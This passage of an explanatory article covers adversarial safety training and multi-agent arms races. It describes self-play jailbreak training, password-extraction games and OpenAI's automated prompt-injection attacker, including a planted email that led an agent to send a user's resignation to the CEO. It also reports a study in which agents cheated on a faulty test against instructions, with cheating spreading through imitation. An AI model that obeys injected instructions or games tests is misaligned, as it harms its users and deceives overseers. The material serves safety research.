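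Dharna and colleagues found that feedback had a larger effect in a second game, where programs try to trick a language model into revealing a password. With feedback, their methods typically got past the fifth and sixth defences in 60% to 100% of attempts, and without it they never did. Dharna and colleagues infer that the solutions were probably not in the training data. However, the feedback also identified which defence to attack next, so without it the model may have been able to produce a suitable trick but lacked the information to select it.

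Renaming a familiar game does not rule out recall. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe by leaving out its name and replacing X and O with B and W, and also tested more difficult reformulations. The models often worked out the hidden structure from the rules and could then have used memorised positions.

Li and colleagues invented games with hidden rules that contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. GPT-6 Astra's normalised score rose by 23.8 points between its early and late attempts. In a separate comparison, two other models that kept no memory between attempts hardly improved or got worse. Language models can evidently learn rules they could not have recalled, although these games had no opponent that was also learning.

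An experiment on arms races could add hidden rules of this kind to hide-and-seek. Suppose, for example, that ramps sink under an agent's weight and locked boxes slowly attract loose ones. Before any games, researchers would describe the visible objects to the model and ask it many times for strategies and counters. They would then run the game repeatedly under three conditions:

| Condition | What it would show |
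|---|---|
| Both sides keep notes | Which strategies appear, and in what order |
| One side keeps notes against an opponent that never changes | Which strategies appear without an adapting opponent |
| Neither side keeps notes | Which strategies the model can produce afresh in each game |

If a strategy is on the model's original list, or appears just as often without notes, it is not good evidence that the agents discovered something through play. Better evidence would be a strategy that is missing from the list and appears only after the agents have had a chance to learn the hidden rules.

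Comparing the first two conditions would also help show whether a defence is a response to the attack, provided the unchanging opponent in the second condition never attacks. The test with a frozen rival serves the same purpose for reinforcement-learning agents.

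## What do these arms races mean for the safety of AI systems?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for malware. People then look for wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals, and developers train the next version to resist them. Several research groups have moved this slow contest into training, where one model learns to attack while another learns to resist. Unplanned arms races could also begin between agents that companies deploy for other purposes.

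### A model that attacks itself

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single language model to do both jobs. Each round of their method, Self-RedTeam, has four steps:

1. As attacker, the model receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. It tries to make a harmful request look innocent, or a harmless one look suspicious.
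2. As defender, the same model answers the rewritten request. Each role reasons in private before it writes.
3. A second model, the judge, labels whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

The defender earns reward for harmless answers, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker gets the opposite reward for each of these. Half of the original requests are harmless so that the defender can't win by refusing everything. The attacker also loses reward if it rewrites a harmful request into a harmless one, or the reverse.

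### What the safety theorem proves

Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium answers every prompt safely, in an idealised version of the game. An unsafe answer scores −1 for the defender, a safe answer scores at least 0, and a plain refusal scores exactly 0. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt leads to an unsafe answer. An attacker that always sent this prompt would hold the defender to −1.
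2. At equilibrium the attacker cannot gain by switching to that prompt, so the defender's score must already be −1.
3. A defender that refused everything would score 0. The defender could therefore gain by switching, which contradicts the assumption of an equilibrium.

The proof assumes the judge is always right. If the judge passes a harmful answer as safe, an equilibrium can include that answer. Liu and colleagues also state that the theorem does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium, and learners can cycle through strategies indefinitely even in simpler games.

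The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. For such a model, the same steps show only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. On a prompt that the attacker never sends, the defender could still answer unsafely half the time if its other answers scored +1.

The other gap is in step 3, which uses a defender that refuses everything. To connect the theorem to the actual training, Liu and colleagues restrict the game to defenders that do not refuse harmless requests, which rules that defender out. The proof still works if some permitted defender is always safe, for example one that refuses all harmful requests and safely answers all others. But that defender would have to recognise every harmful request in any disguise, which is the ability the training is meant to produce.

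### What Self-RedTeam achieved

Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. Because its defender never changed, that attacker had no reason to abandon a tactic that worked. It used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% of Self-RedTeam's.

Liu and colleagues report cuts in attack success of up to 95% across 14 benchmarks. That figure matches a result on plainly worded requests, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers 6.3% of the time before the training and 0.3% afterwards. On disguised requests from the WildJailbreak benchmark, the rate fell from 67.5% to 21.4%, a large improvement, though many attacks still succeeded.

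Liu and colleagues also used three automated attack methods that adapt their prompts to the target model. Against the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, the success rate of one method fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. Another method, which spreads its attack over several messages, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

Training against an attacker that learns did help. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 37.2% of the time against a 14-billion-parameter model trained with Self-RedTeam, compared with 50.5% against the same model trained on a fixed set of attacks.

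A model trained this way might learn to get high scores from its judge without becoming safer. To check, Liu and colleagues trained a model with a different judge and scored it with the original one. It did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than the model trained with the original judge. So the gains probably don't come from one judge's quirks, although both judges could miss the same problems.

### Separate attackers and cooperating models

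Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that one model shouldn't play both attacker and defender, because a model able to write harmful attacks is bound to be unsafe as a defender. They also object to making the game zero-sum, because an attacker might then win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer.

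Paulus and colleagues' method, AdvGame, trains an attacker and a defender as separate models. The attacker is rewarded when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so it has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. The judge picks the better of two answers, which the researchers consider more reliable than scoring each answer.

A common automated attack succeeded 45.0% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-7B, 37.2% after Self-RedTeam training and 7.2% after AdvGame training. Self-RedTeam did slightly better than AdvGame against a method that can produce unreadable text, which AdvGame was not designed to resist. Paulus and colleagues also tried AdvGame with an attacker that learned only the required format. Attack success was then higher on the WildJailbreak benchmark, at 16.6% instead of 8.5%, but barely changed on HarmBench, at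 5.1% instead of 4.7%. The benefit of training against a learning attacker therefore depends on the benchmark.

After AdvGame training, Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 69.9% of harmless requests written to look suspicious, down from 98.8%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, trained two models to cooperate instead. In their method, WaltzRL, one model answers the user and the other checks the answer and suggests changes if it is unsafe or needlessly refuses. The main reward for a suggestion is

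score of the revised answer − score of the first answer.

Both of WaltzRL's models, the adviser and the model it advises, stay in use after training, so a jailbreak has to get past both. Unsafe answers on WildJailbreak fell from 39.0% to 4.6%, and refusals on a set of harmless requests fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. When only the adviser learned, these rates were 8.1% and 22.4%. Training two models together can improve safety even when they are not opponents. However, WaltzRL used a fixed set of attacks, with no attacker looking for new ones.

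All three groups tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WildJailbreak:

| Method | What trains | Attack success before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One model in two opposing roles | 67.5% | 21.4% |
| AdvGame | Separate attacker and defender | 58.6% | 6.4% |
| WaltzRL | Answering model and adviser | 39.0% | 4.6% |

Each row uses the same untrained model, so the differences in the "before" column must come from how each group ran and judged the test. The "after" figures are therefore not a valid ranking of the methods.

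### Automated attackers at OpenAI

Agents that read web pages and emails face another kind of attack, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material they read. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning against the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker tests an injection in a simulator and revises it before submitting it, using the agent's actions and its full reasoning, which outside attackers do not get.

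In one attack, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found and released that version to all Atlas users. It also plans to use techniques from real attacks in the same process. Even so, OpenAI writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

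Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) scaled this up in *GPT-Red*, training an attacker of the same name with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent production models. In smaller controlled runs, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist its current strategy, and the attacker then switched to a new one. Later versions of the attacker did better against almost every saved defender, old or new, so there was little sign of cycling.

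In the same study, an attacker facing a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When it faced a varied group of defenders, it learned to probe each one for its particular weaknesses. Varied opponents similarly produce more adaptable players in games.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the finished attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its flaws). Some of this advantage came from testing attacks on the defender first. GPT-5.5, which was not specially trained to attack, roughly matched the humans with a single attempt and did much better when it could also test attacks first. After practising on a simulation of the vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

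OpenAI trained its production model, GPT-5.6, on GPT-Red's attacks after GPT-Red had finished training, so the attacker was no longer adapting to the model. Across several releases, however, the process resembles a slow arms race, because OpenAI used earlier attackers in the same way and expects each stronger model to help train the next attacker.

These methods also produce a strong attacker that someone could misuse. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and separate from the models it releases.

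### Would the defences hold against a new attacker?

After nine rounds of defensive training, the Go program KataGo typically beat its old attackers, but a newly trained attacker could still beat it in most games. The same could happen with language models. OpenAI reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which are placed in the user's own message, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. But the model had trained on attacks by GPT-Red, so this result is closer to KataGo's record against its old attackers than to its record against a new one.

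Harder tests gave less extreme results. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back whole types of task. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on these tests, although labeling errors account for some of the failures. In another test, GPT-Red could try out its attacks on GPT-5.6 first, and fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. This is better evidence of robustness because GPT-Red could adapt its prompts to the new model, but a test in which the attacker's weights could also adapt would provide stronger evidence.

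Supporters of these methods can reply that the comparison with Go is too pessimistic. Liu and colleagues' models became more resistant to three attack methods they had not trained against, which suggests they learned something general. A language model can also refuse a request, whereas Go has no move that guarantees a player won't lose. OpenAI wants to find attacks before outsiders do, keep retraining, and make successful attacks harder, and it does not claim to have produced an unbeatable model.

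The last point is the strongest, because a deployed model may change before an outside attacker has finished training against it. The attackers that beat KataGo could train for as long as they needed against a program that had stopped learning. The ability to refuse helps less, because a model has to recognise an attack before it can refuse it, and attackers train to avoid being recognised.

A decisive test would freeze the model and train several new attackers against it, from different starting points and with increasing amounts of computing power. Researchers would do the same to a copy trained only against a fixed set of attacks, and check that both models refuse harmless requests equally rarely. If new attackers needed ten times as much training to break the first model, the arms race would have provided real protection. If they needed about the same amount for both, the first model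 would mainly have learned to beat its old opponents.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated tests with known jailbreaks and ran new ones with its latest automated attackers. The new tests are a better measure of the model's resistance to attack, especially if those attackers trained against the finished model.

### Arms races nobody planned

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers mostly build and test AI systems in isolation, although these systems will increasingly interact with one another. It argues that deployed agents could put each other under pressure to gain new abilities, as the hide-and-seek agents did. Researchers can stop and inspect this process in a laboratory, but among deployed agents it might continue without anyone keeping track of it.

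The same pressure can arise without reinforcement learning, because users abandon agents that lose negotiations, developers copy the ones that win, and agents can adapt using information from earlier encounters. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which language-model agents played a cooperation game over several generations, and new agents could inherit successful strategies. Groups based on Claude kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Groups based on GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, which a test of one agent in one game would not have revealed.

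Agents that react to each other can also cause trouble even if they don't learn. In May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while automated trading programs acted faster than people could respond. Later studies concluded that these programs made the crash worse by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, though they did not start it.

More recent experiments come closer to how companies use language models. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

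Ordinary exposure to other agents was enough to change the models' behaviour without any change to their weights. But this was imitation among teammates rather than an arms race, since no agent gained by defeating another or had to counter another's strategy. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The effect was limited too, as Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

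Testers could have found this weakness with a single agent by showing it a made-up record in which a teammate's cheat was accepted, but only if they had thought to try it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, also report failures in groups of agents, including groups competing for shared resources, that they could not reduce to the behaviour of individual agents.

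The evidence for the different parts of the argument varies a lot:

| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Agents that train against each other develop strategies nobody specified | Observed in many simulated games |
| Released language models behave differently after seeing other agents' work | Observed in experiments |
| Automated systems can amplify each other's actions | Observed in real markets, with trading programs |
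| Learning agents can become chaotic, so that tiny differences lead to very different behaviour | Shown in theory and small games; Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in frontier AI |
| Deployed agents drive each other to develop dangerous new abilities | Extrapolated from games |

### Are these risks overstated?

The last claim in the table arguably goes too far. The hide-and-seek agents played hundreds of millions of games, and the results changed their weights. Companies rarely train deployed agents against each other in this way, and a model's weights usually stay fixed between releases. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that systems of interacting advanced agents are still rare and often tightly controlled, and that researchers have mostly studied them through small, abstract games.

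Language models may also respond to each other too little for an arms race, which depends on each side adjusting to the other. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that paired agents moved towards their partners' choices much as people did, but showed little of the mutual adjustment seen between people. The experiment involved shared decisions about risk, though, so agents with more to gain from outwitting a rival might behave differently.

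Arms races can happen even when agents' weights are fixed. Language-model agents can rewrite their own programs or keep notes between games, as in Core War and the recent version of hide-and-seek. Developers can also adapt the agents. Prompt injection is probably the clearest current example, since attackers change their methods and OpenAI retrains its agents in response. That contest moves at the pace of software updates, which leaves more time for testing than if the agents updated themselves after every encounter.

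There are therefore strong grounds for doubting that today's deployed agents are already in an arms race like the one in hide-and-seek. The grounds for doubting that testing agents one at a time misses important behaviour are much weaker, because Vaid's agents changed without any training. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents as they will be deployed and letting them interact for many rounds in a controlled setting. If developers also saved earlier versions of each agent, they could run those versions against updated rivals to find out whether the agents had started to adapt to one another.
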